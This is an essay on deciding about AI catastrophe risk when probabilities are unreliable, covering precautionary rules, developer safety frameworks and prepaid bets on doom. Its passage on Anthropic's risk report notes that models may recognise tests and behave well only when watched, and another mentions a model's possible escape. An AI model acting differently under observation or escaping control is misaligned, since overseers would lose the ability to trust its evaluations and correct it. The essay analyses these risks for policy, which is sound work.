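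Some arguments about the long-term future come close to Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, citing the tiny chance that everyday actions could affect the future of humanity. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives in expectation, far more than the price of a pint. A donor who supports AI research only because of numbers like these faces all the problems of fanaticism.

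She also has to know whether her action makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Buying the pint might be just as likely to cause one as to prevent one. A donation to AI safety might also do harm, for instance by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If the $1,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9 in 10 billion chance of causing it, the expected number of lives saved falls from 0.8 to 0.08. To judge which chance is larger, she would need to know a good deal about the research.

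## How can one decide without a trusted probability?

A government that trusts none of the published estimates still has to decide whether to pay for precautions against AI. It might believe only that the risk lies between two figures. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability, and use it when the evidence doesn't justify a single number.

Adam Elga gives a good example in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), although he argues against using ranges of probabilities. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Someone who put the chance that the next object will be toothpaste at 54% would struggle to explain why she hadn't said 44%.

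One can think of the range as a committee whose members each have an exact credence that fits the evidence. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If their credences in an AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 10%, she believes that a catastrophe is less likely than not, but she has no view on whether its probability is above 2%.

### One precaution, several rules

Suppose that is the range for this century, and that a precaution would halve the risk, whatever it is. Suppose also that people would be as unwilling to accept the precaution's drawbacks as a 1% chance of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the precaution counts as a loss of 1. The expected losses are then as follows.

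| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 2% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Precaution | 1.05 | 2 | 6 |

The precaution pays only if the risk exceeds 2%, and the range extends to both sides of that figure.

The simplest rule is to average the range and treat the result as an ordinary probability. The midpoint is 5.05%, so the government should buy the precaution. But using the midpoint means treating every percentage point as equally likely, so that the risk is about ten times as likely to be above 1% as below it. If we instead consider the risk as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is

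(10% − 0.1%) ÷ ln 100 ≈ 2.15%,

and the precaution barely pays. If the top of the range were 9% instead of 10%, this average would be 1.98% and the precaution would no longer pay. So a government that couldn't choose a probability now has to choose a way of averaging, which can be just as hard to justify.

The government could also use the worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave its standard mathematical form in 1989. The rule compares each option's highest expected loss within the range of probabilities. That loss is 10 without the precaution and 6 with it, so under this rule the government should buy the precaution, as it should at any price below 5. The choice here depends on the top of the range and would be the same if the range ran from one in a trillion to 10%. Anyone who could persuade the government to raise the top of the range could therefore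 also persuade it to spend more.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Buying the precaution is best if the probability is above 2%, and doing nothing is best if it is below, so the government may do either. It may not buy a second product that also halves the risk but costs twice as much, because that is never the best option. This rule reflects how little the government knows, but it doesn't help the government decide whether to buy the precaution.

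### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that people who use ranges can end up turning down free money. Take a claim to which someone gives a probability between 10% and 80%. She knows that she will get two offers, one right after the other:

- Bet A pays her $15 if the claim is false and costs her $10 if it is true.
- Bet B pays her $15 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false.

If she accepts both, she gains $5 whatever happens. Bet A is worth taking only if the claim's probability is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. Since her range includes values above 60% and below 40%, the permissive rule lets her refuse each bet in turn. Someone with an exact credence would always accept at least one of them, because every credence is below 60% or above 40%.

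A government could make a similar mistake with the precaution. Suppose it pays in two equal instalments and gets no protection until it has paid both. It starts because the risk might be 5%, then cancels halfway because the risk might be 0.5%. The permissive rule allows both decisions, yet the government has spent half the money and reduced no risk. A government that used a single probability would never do this unless it had learned something between the two decisions.

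One reply is that people should choose a whole plan instead of judging each step separately. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both under every probability in the range, so even the permissive rule forbids a plan to refuse both. Elga objects that once bet A is in the past, it doesn't affect what the bettor could win or lose on bet B. If she could reasonably refuse bet B on its own, it is hard to see why she couldn't refuse it now. This may be a serious problem for a theory of rational belief, but governments can often avoid it in practice by committing money for several years and requiring new evidence before anyone cancels a programme.

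### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties on health and the environment rely on a precautionary principle instead of a formal rule. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a fairly weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A minister who accepted this couldn't reject the precaution in the example just because nobody had proved that the risk was above 2%. But she would still have to judge whether the precaution was cost-effective, which depends on the risk.

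The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. A company that wanted to build a more capable AI would have to show that doing so was safe.

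The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but others may die without it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Similarly, a pause in AI development could delay medical advances or let a less careful developer take the lead.

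Sunstein's point also affects the worst-case rule. Suppose the precaution might backfire and raise the risk by half instead of halving it. Its highest expected loss is then 16 (15 from a 15% risk, plus the precaution's cost of 1), compared with 10 for doing nothing, so the rule now favours doing nothing. People who use this rule only to argue for restrictions have usually not considered how much harm the restrictions could do.

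Sunstein still thinks it can make sense to guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to define when in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which builds on the work of John Rawls. He considers the worst-case rule reasonable under four conditions:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
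- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic and not merely conceivable.

The last condition excludes Pascal's mugger. Sceptics and worried researchers disagree partly about whether it also excludes an AI catastrophe. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a person with an incurable illness may care a great deal about what faster progress in AI could bring. It also fails in the worked example. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the precaution does as much harm as 80 million expected deaths, which is a large sacrifice. The worst-case rule is much easier to defend for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing a model before its release.

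### Policies that help either way

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The precaution in the example fails this test because it costs 1 and, at a risk of 0.1%, prevents an expected loss of only 0.05. It would pass if it had other benefits worth at least 0.95. Better defences against hacking might pass, since hospitals and banks need them whether or not AI threatens humanity.

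Narayanan and Kapoor developed this proposal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can remain in control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it (not the resilience of a probability). Their recommendations include requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and helping defenders use AI. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because a failure at one of those companies could then affect everyone.

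However, some of their proposals would not help at every level of risk. They favour competition and the open release of models, but acknowledge that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who thinks the risk could be 10% can therefore support incident reporting but oppose open release.

A reader of the 2024 essay asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Doing nothing is a fine policy if the risk is 0.1%, but if the risk is 10%, its expected loss is 4 higher than the precaution's. A government that can't trust any estimate has no more reason to assume the risk is below 2% than above it. Unreliable estimates therefore weaken the case for confidently doing nothing as much as the case for confidently imposing restrictions.

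Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments must justify restrictions on freedom still applies. But it isn't evidence that the risk is small, and it is a weaker objection to measures that restrict freedom very little.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND developed a more systematic way to look for policies that work under different assumptions. Their method, robust decision making, which they described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), is meant for deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again.

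For example, a water agency in Southern California used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater, all at once. The agency could look for ways to make the plan less vulnerable to this combination without first agreeing on its probability.

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one for the situation that arises. In the AI example, the government could also pay 0.1 for monitoring now and buy the precaution only if the monitoring showed a risk above 2%.

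| | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Buy the precaution now | 0.95 | 0 |
| Monitor, and buy if necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Monitoring is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is always close if the warning comes in time. If there is more than about a 21% chance that monitoring would miss a 10% risk or detect it too late, buying the precaution now has the smaller maximum regret. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have good reason to monitor and adapt, while those who expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities have much less reason to rely on warnings.

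### Irreversible steps

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more have an extra reason to delay an irreversible decision, because they can't use what they learn later to undo it. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because anyone can copy them.

Imagine a company that can publish a model today or test it for a year first. Publishing today brings a benefit of 2, in the same units as before, and publishing after a year brings 1.8. The risk of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 10%, and the tests will show which.

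| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish today | +1.9 | −8 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +1.7 | 0 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

Publishing today is the best choice only if the company is more than 97.6% sure that the risk is the lower one. The company doesn't need an exact credence to decide, because it should wait if it is clearly less sure than that.

Tests can also be wrong. If one dangerous model in ten passes, the 0 for testing in the last column becomes −0.82. Testing would still be better than publishing today for almost everyone, but someone who gave the lower risk less than about a one-in-three chance would do better never to publish.

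Waiting can also do permanent harm. Some people would die during the year who might have lived with the model's help, and a rival might publish a more dangerous model in the meantime. The argument for delay is therefore strongest when a company can learn a lot quickly and nobody else is about to take the same step.

### How AI developers decided in 2026

AI companies rarely base their decisions on a p(doom). They more often use capability thresholds, which list dangerous things a model might be able to do and the safeguards it would then require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

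On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, after further tests, the company believed Astra did meet the threshold.

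OpenAI acted before it was sure, as the precautionary principle recommends. But it can't have meant "cannot rule out" literally, since nobody can completely rule out that a much weaker model has some hidden ability. It must have thought the chance was high enough to justify acting. If a company would tighten its controls at a 5% chance that a model had crossed the threshold, but not at a 1% chance, it is making a judgement about probability and severity, even if nobody there writes it down. It is treating a missed danger as between 20 and 100 times as bad as unnecessary controls.

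The company also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for serious security alerts during such work. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt makes sense here even without an exact probability, because a short pause is easy to reverse and a model's escape may not be.

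In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on similar arguments. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company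 had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public.

A safety case can be more informative than a p(doom) because reviewers can examine each claim and the evidence for it, though they still have to decide what "acceptably safe" means. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, each with a veto. This resembles the committee of credences, except that a training run goes ahead only if every member approves. If the managers put the risk of a serious accident at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and all consider anything above 2% too high, the most worried manager stops the run. The decision then depends heavily on who is on the panel, and because all the managers work for a company that wants the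 model, the panel may not include anyone that worried.

Anthropic rates some risks in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic had raised this rating from "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Greater uncertainty alone can justify a higher estimate. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, widening their range from 0.1%–1% to 0.1%–10% raises the average from 0.39% to 2.15%, although the lower figures are still possible.

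Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the argument behind the rating, and its main claims are openly probabilistic. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that widely affects their behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. The headings of the argument don't attach numbers to these phrases. If, for example, "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk from this source is at most 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the limit is 2%. Both limits fit Anthropic's wording, but many people would accept a 0.4% risk and reject a 2% risk.

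The claim that such misalignment is very unlikely also rests on several weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, the training methods and tests of the models' behaviour. Like the safety arguments for the collider, these give the most support if their flaws are unrelated. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, both the current results and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

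A low risk for each model can add up to a high risk overall. If companies release 20 generations of models and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Someone could agree with every "low" rating and still have a p(doom) near 10%. The ratings also don't determine what a company will release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a more powerful internal model, but wasn't slowing its AI development in general.

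OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all companies share a set of capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger, so to decide where to put a limit, people would still have to judge how likely they are to lose control of a model that passes it.

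## How do bets on the end of the world work?

Anyone can state a high probability of catastrophe without risking anything, so sceptics sometimes ask people who do to bet on it. In Ramsey's account of belief, the price a person would pay for a bet reveals her credence. But that price is uninformative when the bet is on the end of the world. A ticket that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone is worthless both to somebody who is sure it won't and to somebody who is sure it will, because the second person expects both herself and whoever owes her the money to be dead.

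Changing the odds doesn't make a bet on extinction work. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and Ben thinks there is almost no chance. Ben promises her $1,000 if everyone dies, and she promises him $1 if they don't. By Anna's estimate the odds are heavily in her favor, but she can't collect if she wins because everyone will be dead, so she can only lose $1.

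Ordinary bets work for less drastic predictions about AI. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out one that five people agreed to in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Nobody pays until the result is known, under what the document calls an "honor commitment".

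At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, assuming that people will be around to settle the bet. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to explosive growth, a 40% chance to AI killing everyone before it happens, and a 45% chance to neither. She should join MacAskill's side even though 15% is below the break-even figure, because she would win four times her stake and thinks she is only three times as likely to have to pay as to win.

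### Paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet, Ben gives Anna money now, and she repays him with interest if the world has not ended by a set date. If it does end by then, she has had the money to spend in the meantime and never has to repay it. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy" because Anna, unlike an insurer, pays out only if there is no disaster.

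The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human aims ends the world before 1 January 2030.

In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought AI as capable as people was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year. As Grilo (2024) describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The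 payment is due in January 2028, and Grilo plans to direct it to an animal welfare charity.

Colbourn made a similar bet with Caplan, who paid him $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, on his blog *Bet On It*, 21 April 2026).

| Bet | Paid in advance | Repayment if the world survives | Yearly interest, after inflation |
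|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | 21% |

Caplan later reposted the 2017 terms unchanged, and Grilo had announced no amendment by late August 2026.

All three bets are about something much narrower than existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If an AI took permanent control of the world but left some people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions, but Yudkowsky would still owe the $200. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. In Grilo's bet, Colbourn owes nothing if he and all his heirs are dead, whether or not AI killed them.

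### What the terms reveal about the payer

Whether Ben accepts these terms, paying 1 now to get back 2 later, depends both on how likely he thinks survival is and on what he would otherwise have done with the money while he waited. If the wait didn't matter, accepting would mean he thinks survival is more likely than not.

Let p be Ben's credence that the world will end before the repayment date, m the multiple he gets back after inflation, T the number of years he waits, and r the yearly return he could earn after inflation.

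Suppose that without the bet he would spend the money now. To put a value on waiting, assume that if survival were certain, he would be equally happy to spend the money today or to invest it and spend the proceeds later. Any chance that the world ends then makes spending now better than investing. A guaranteed repayment of m in T years would be worth m ÷ (1 + r)^T to him today, but he expects to receive it only with probability 1 − p. He gains from the bet if

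(1 − p) × m ÷ (1 + r)^T > 1,

which is the same as

p < 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ m.

Under Grilo's terms, m is 2 and T is 3.67 years. At a return of 5%, (1 + r)^T is 1.20, so the limit is 1 − 0.60, or 40%. Under Caplan's 2017 terms, T is about 13 years, (1 + r)^T is 1.88, and the limit is 6%. Both limits depend heavily on the assumed return, especially the one over 13 years.

| Yearly return | Highest p, 2017 terms | Highest p, 2024 and 2026 terms |
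|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 8% | Never worthwhile | 34% |

Caplan's 2026 bet is a much better deal for him than his 2017 bet because he doubles his money in under four years instead of 13. It is therefore weaker evidence of what he believes. At a 5% return, someone who accepted the 2017 terms instead of spending the money would have to put the risk of the world ending by 2030 below 6%, but someone who put it at one in three could still accept the 2026 terms.

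Now suppose that Ben would otherwise keep the money invested until the repayment date. If the world survives, the bet gives him m and the investment gives him (1 + r)^T. If the world ends, both are worthless. The bet is better if

(1 − p) × m > (1 − p) × (1 + r)^T.

The factor 1 − p is on both sides, so it cancels unless Ben is certain of doom. He should then accept whenever m is greater than (1 + r)^T, however likely he thinks extinction is. Even if he gave extinction a 90% chance, Grilo's terms would bring him €20,000 instead of about €12,000 if he survived, and would cost him nothing extra if he didn't. Someone that worried might be foolish not to spend his savings, but if he would leave them untouched anyway, his fear is no reason to refuse the bet.

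Caplan recognised this in 2017, when he described his bet with Yudkowsky as primarily a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 in 13 years by investing it elsewhere.

Grilo also compared his bet with an investment. He keeps his savings in a fund of global shares and assumed an annual return of 5%, the average for shares from 1900 to 2022. The €10,000 would then have grown to about €12,000, so to match that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average. This threshold applies only if the world survives, since extinction would make his shares worthless too. It therefore depends on how reliably Colbourn would pay, not on the probability of survival. Grilo expected to receive about 90% of the money if the world survived.

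The cancellation isn't quite exact, because an investor can sell early. If AI began to look much more dangerous, Ben could sell his shares and spend the money while there was time, but he couldn't demand early repayment from Anna. He should therefore want a somewhat higher multiple if he thinks he might get a useful warning.

### Why not just take out a loan?

*Loans are bets on doom*, by iter.ca, describes a bet in which an optimist gives a pessimist $100 today and gets $200 back in ten years. This is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end, similar to the balloon loans that banks already offer. No bank will collect its debts after human extinction, so every ordinary loan is also a bet on doom.

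If Anna can borrow from a bank instead of betting with Ben, she should compare only what she would repay each of them if the world survived. If it ends, she repays neither, so her p(doom) doesn't affect this choice either. The bet is better than the loan only if she would repay less.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection in the discussion of Grilo's bet. He argued that Colbourn could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own money, or borrowed it and repaid about €15,000 after four years, instead of repaying €20,000 plus inflation in less time. If Colbourn couldn't afford to donate €10,000, he added, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could repay twice as much later.

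Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral. That is a reasonable concern, but by January 2028 he would have owed about €14,200 at 10%, or about €16,700 even at 15%, and neither sum would have risen with inflation.

Having savings makes the bet harder to justify. Suppose Anna has €30,000 invested at 5% and wants to give €10,000 to a campaign. If she gives it from her savings, the remaining €20,000 will grow to about €23,900 by the time Colbourn's payment is due. If she funds the donation by accepting Grilo's terms instead, her €30,000 will grow to about €35,900, but she will owe €20,000, leaving €15,900. The campaign gets the same amount either way, and the bet costs her about €8,000 if the world survives. The bet does leave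 her more money to spend before the end, but that helps only if she plans to spend more than the €20,000 she would have had anyway.

Colbourn had substantial investments, including start-ups and cryptocurrency, and expected them to more than double if the world survived. If he was right, he would profit by keeping them and repaying Grilo later. But that would be true even if he were certain that AI was harmless, so this reason for accepting the bet doesn't depend on his p(doom).

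Colbourn's main reason was publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was, and thought the bet would be worthwhile if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. A bank loan could not have given him publicity, and the long discussion under Grilo's post suggests that he got some. He also believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether, because Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety.

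One participant in that discussion objected to people accepting bad financial terms for publicity while presenting the bet as a test of belief. Colbourn denied that the terms were bad, because he thought he had an even chance of never having to repay. At those odds, he would receive €10,000 and repay €10,000 on average. But he would have had the same chance of never having to repay a cheap loan.

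### Getting the money back

Ben also has to worry about whether Anna will pay. The more sincerely she expects the world to end, the less reason she has to keep any money for afterwards. If she spends everything by 2029 and the world is still here in 2030, Ben may win the bet but be unable to collect.

If q is the chance that Anna pays, given that the world survives, then a Ben who would otherwise spend the money now needs

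(1 − p) × q × m > (1 + r)^T.

A 10% chance of default lowers the limit for Grilo's terms from 40% to 34%. In Econlib's article, Jones suggested that for $1 today, a repayment of $2 in 12 years should be plenty if the pessimist put up collateral, but that distrust might raise it to $4 if she didn't. An optimist who considered both offers equally good would be assuming that a pessimist without collateral had only a 50% chance of paying.

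Requiring collateral can defeat the purpose of the bet. Suppose Ben gives Anna €10,000, and she has to put €20,000 into a locked account to guarantee the repayment. If the world ends, that €20,000 is still in the account. She could have spent it on a campaign to stop the catastrophe without needing Ben's money.

Collateral works better if Anna can use it in the meantime. A reader of Jones's article pointed out that someone who mortgages her house has both the money and a place to live until the world ends. Colbourn was willing to offer a house he owned as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. He also considered contracts that run automatically on a cryptocurrency network, but these would have required him to lock up far more than he owed, in case the cryptocurrency lost value.

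Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums involved. MacAskill and Moll rely on reputation too, but it is weaker security for a prepaid bet. If Anna became convinced in late 2029 that everyone had a few weeks left, she might think that spending Ben's money on a last attempt to prevent the catastrophe mattered more than her reputation. Grilo considered this possibility, but he expected the world to look about as dangerous at the end of 2027 as it did when they made the bet, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default. Colbourn rejected the idea of breaking his word, and blamed the danger from AI partly on people who, for short-term gain, damage what everyone shares.

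A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to make the promise more binding by using a deed, a formal document that in many countries can make even a promise of a gift legally binding. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes bruce's gift of $5,000 to PauseAI US. In a separate agreement, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. Each gift is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive then.

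The two gifts amount to interest of roughly 20% a year, close to Grilo's terms. But bruce is due to get back more than half of the original $5,000 after 16 months, and will find out early whether Colbourn keeps his promises. The condition is more generous to Colbourn than the one in Grilo's bet. If a catastrophe killed nine-tenths of humanity, Colbourn would owe bruce nothing, but he would still owe Grilo €20,000 if he or any heir survived. Still, bruce does not claim that a court would certainly enforce the deed, and published the template partly so that others could improve it.

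### What a bet shows about belief

If Anna has no savings and can't borrow elsewhere, her acceptance does show something about her credence, because the highest probability of the world ending at which Ben should offer the bet is also the lowest at which she should accept it. At a return of 5%, Grilo's terms would make sense for her only if she gave the end of the world more than a 40% chance. Caplan's 2017 terms would require only 6%, so by this measure Colbourn's bets are better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's.

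But 5% may be the wrong figure for someone in that position. People who can't get credit often need money badly, and would give up a lot later to have some now. These three people would all be on the borderline of accepting Grilo's money:

- Someone who wants 5% a year to wait for money, and gives the end of the world a 40% chance.
- Someone who wants 14% a year, and gives it a 20% chance.
- Someone who wants 21% a year, and is certain that the world will survive.

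Ben can't tell them apart by the terms they accept. He also can't write a contract that separates their impatience from their fear, because a debt due only if the world survives is no different from an ordinary debt. He would need to know how each of them handles money when no catastrophe is in question.

The parties may also have motives other than their beliefs about the risk. In the comments on Caplan's 2017 post, Yudkowsky warned that his bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars the year before, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting this pattern by giving Caplan a stake in the world's survival. The stakes were only $100 and $200, so neither man had much to lose by being wrong.

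Another commenter there described a more informative kind of bet. In 2008, he had paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky had agreed to pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human aims and the world survives it. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. A bank loan can't imitate this, because the repayment depends on something people could observe in a surviving world. By offering 100 times the money, Yudkowsky implied that if the world survives, probably nobody will have built such an AI. But that is compatible with almost any p(doom), since he might expect either that the AI will kill everyone or that nobody will build it.

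The repayments also won't prove much about who was right. If Colbourn pays Grilo in January 2028, the world will have survived a period that Colbourn thought had an even chance of ending it and that Grilo considered almost perfectly safe. Someone who had thought each of them equally likely to be right should then lower her probability that Colbourn's estimate was correct from one-half to one-third. She would be changing her opinion because the world survived, and could do the same if the two men had never bet.

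## Does refusing to bet show that someone does not believe in the risk?

Colbourn and Yudkowsky bet on their fears, but most people who warn of an AI catastrophe have not. Some economists suspect that these people don't quite believe what they say. They think anyone can make a claim without risking anything, whereas a bet forces a person to say exactly what would prove her wrong and to pay if it happens. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan briefly summarizes his disagreement with Karnofsky about AI, then calls the summary "vague poetry" and gives the literal terms of their bet.

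Caplan also has a test that doesn't involve betting against anyone. He reasons that people who expect the world to end soon should borrow heavily and enjoy the money, since they will probably never have to repay it. In 2026, he wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing this.

The economist Tyler Cowen prefers a test on the stock market. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he argues that people who expect disaster could profit from its first signs by selling the market short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price. In a later post, *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommended put options, contracts that let their owner sell shares at a fixed price however far the market falls. A worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe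 crash and leave the rest of her savings in ordinary investments. Hardly anyone does this, and Cowen suggests that deep down the worriers sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

### Measuring belief by odds

These challenges rely on Ramsey's idea that the odds a person accepts reveal her credence. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. She has to name the price before she knows whether she will buy or sell, so she has no reason to set it too high or too low.

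Ramsey saw that the method was inexact, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and because some people enjoy betting and others hate it. Small stakes solve the first problem, since winning $1 hardly changes how rich anyone is, but they don't help when the event itself changes what money is worth.

Suppose a person is just willing to risk losing L for the chance of winning W if an event happens. Let p be her credence in the event, v₁ the value of a dollar to her if it happens, and v₀ the value of a dollar if it doesn't. Then

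p × v₁ × W = (1 − p) × v₀ × L.

The odds she accepts, L ÷ W, fix the ratio of p × v₁ to (1 − p) × v₀. We can't work out p from them unless we also know how v₁ compares with v₀. The table shows what her credence must be if she is only just willing to risk $1 to win $9.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens | Her credence in the event |
|---|---|
| Twice as much as otherwise | 5% |
| The same | 10% |
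| Half as much | 18% |
| One-hundredth as much | 92% |
| Nothing | She would refuse the bet at any credence |

The first row is like fire insurance. A homeowner may accept worse odds than the chance of a fire justifies because she will need the money more if her house burns down. Extinction belongs in the last row.

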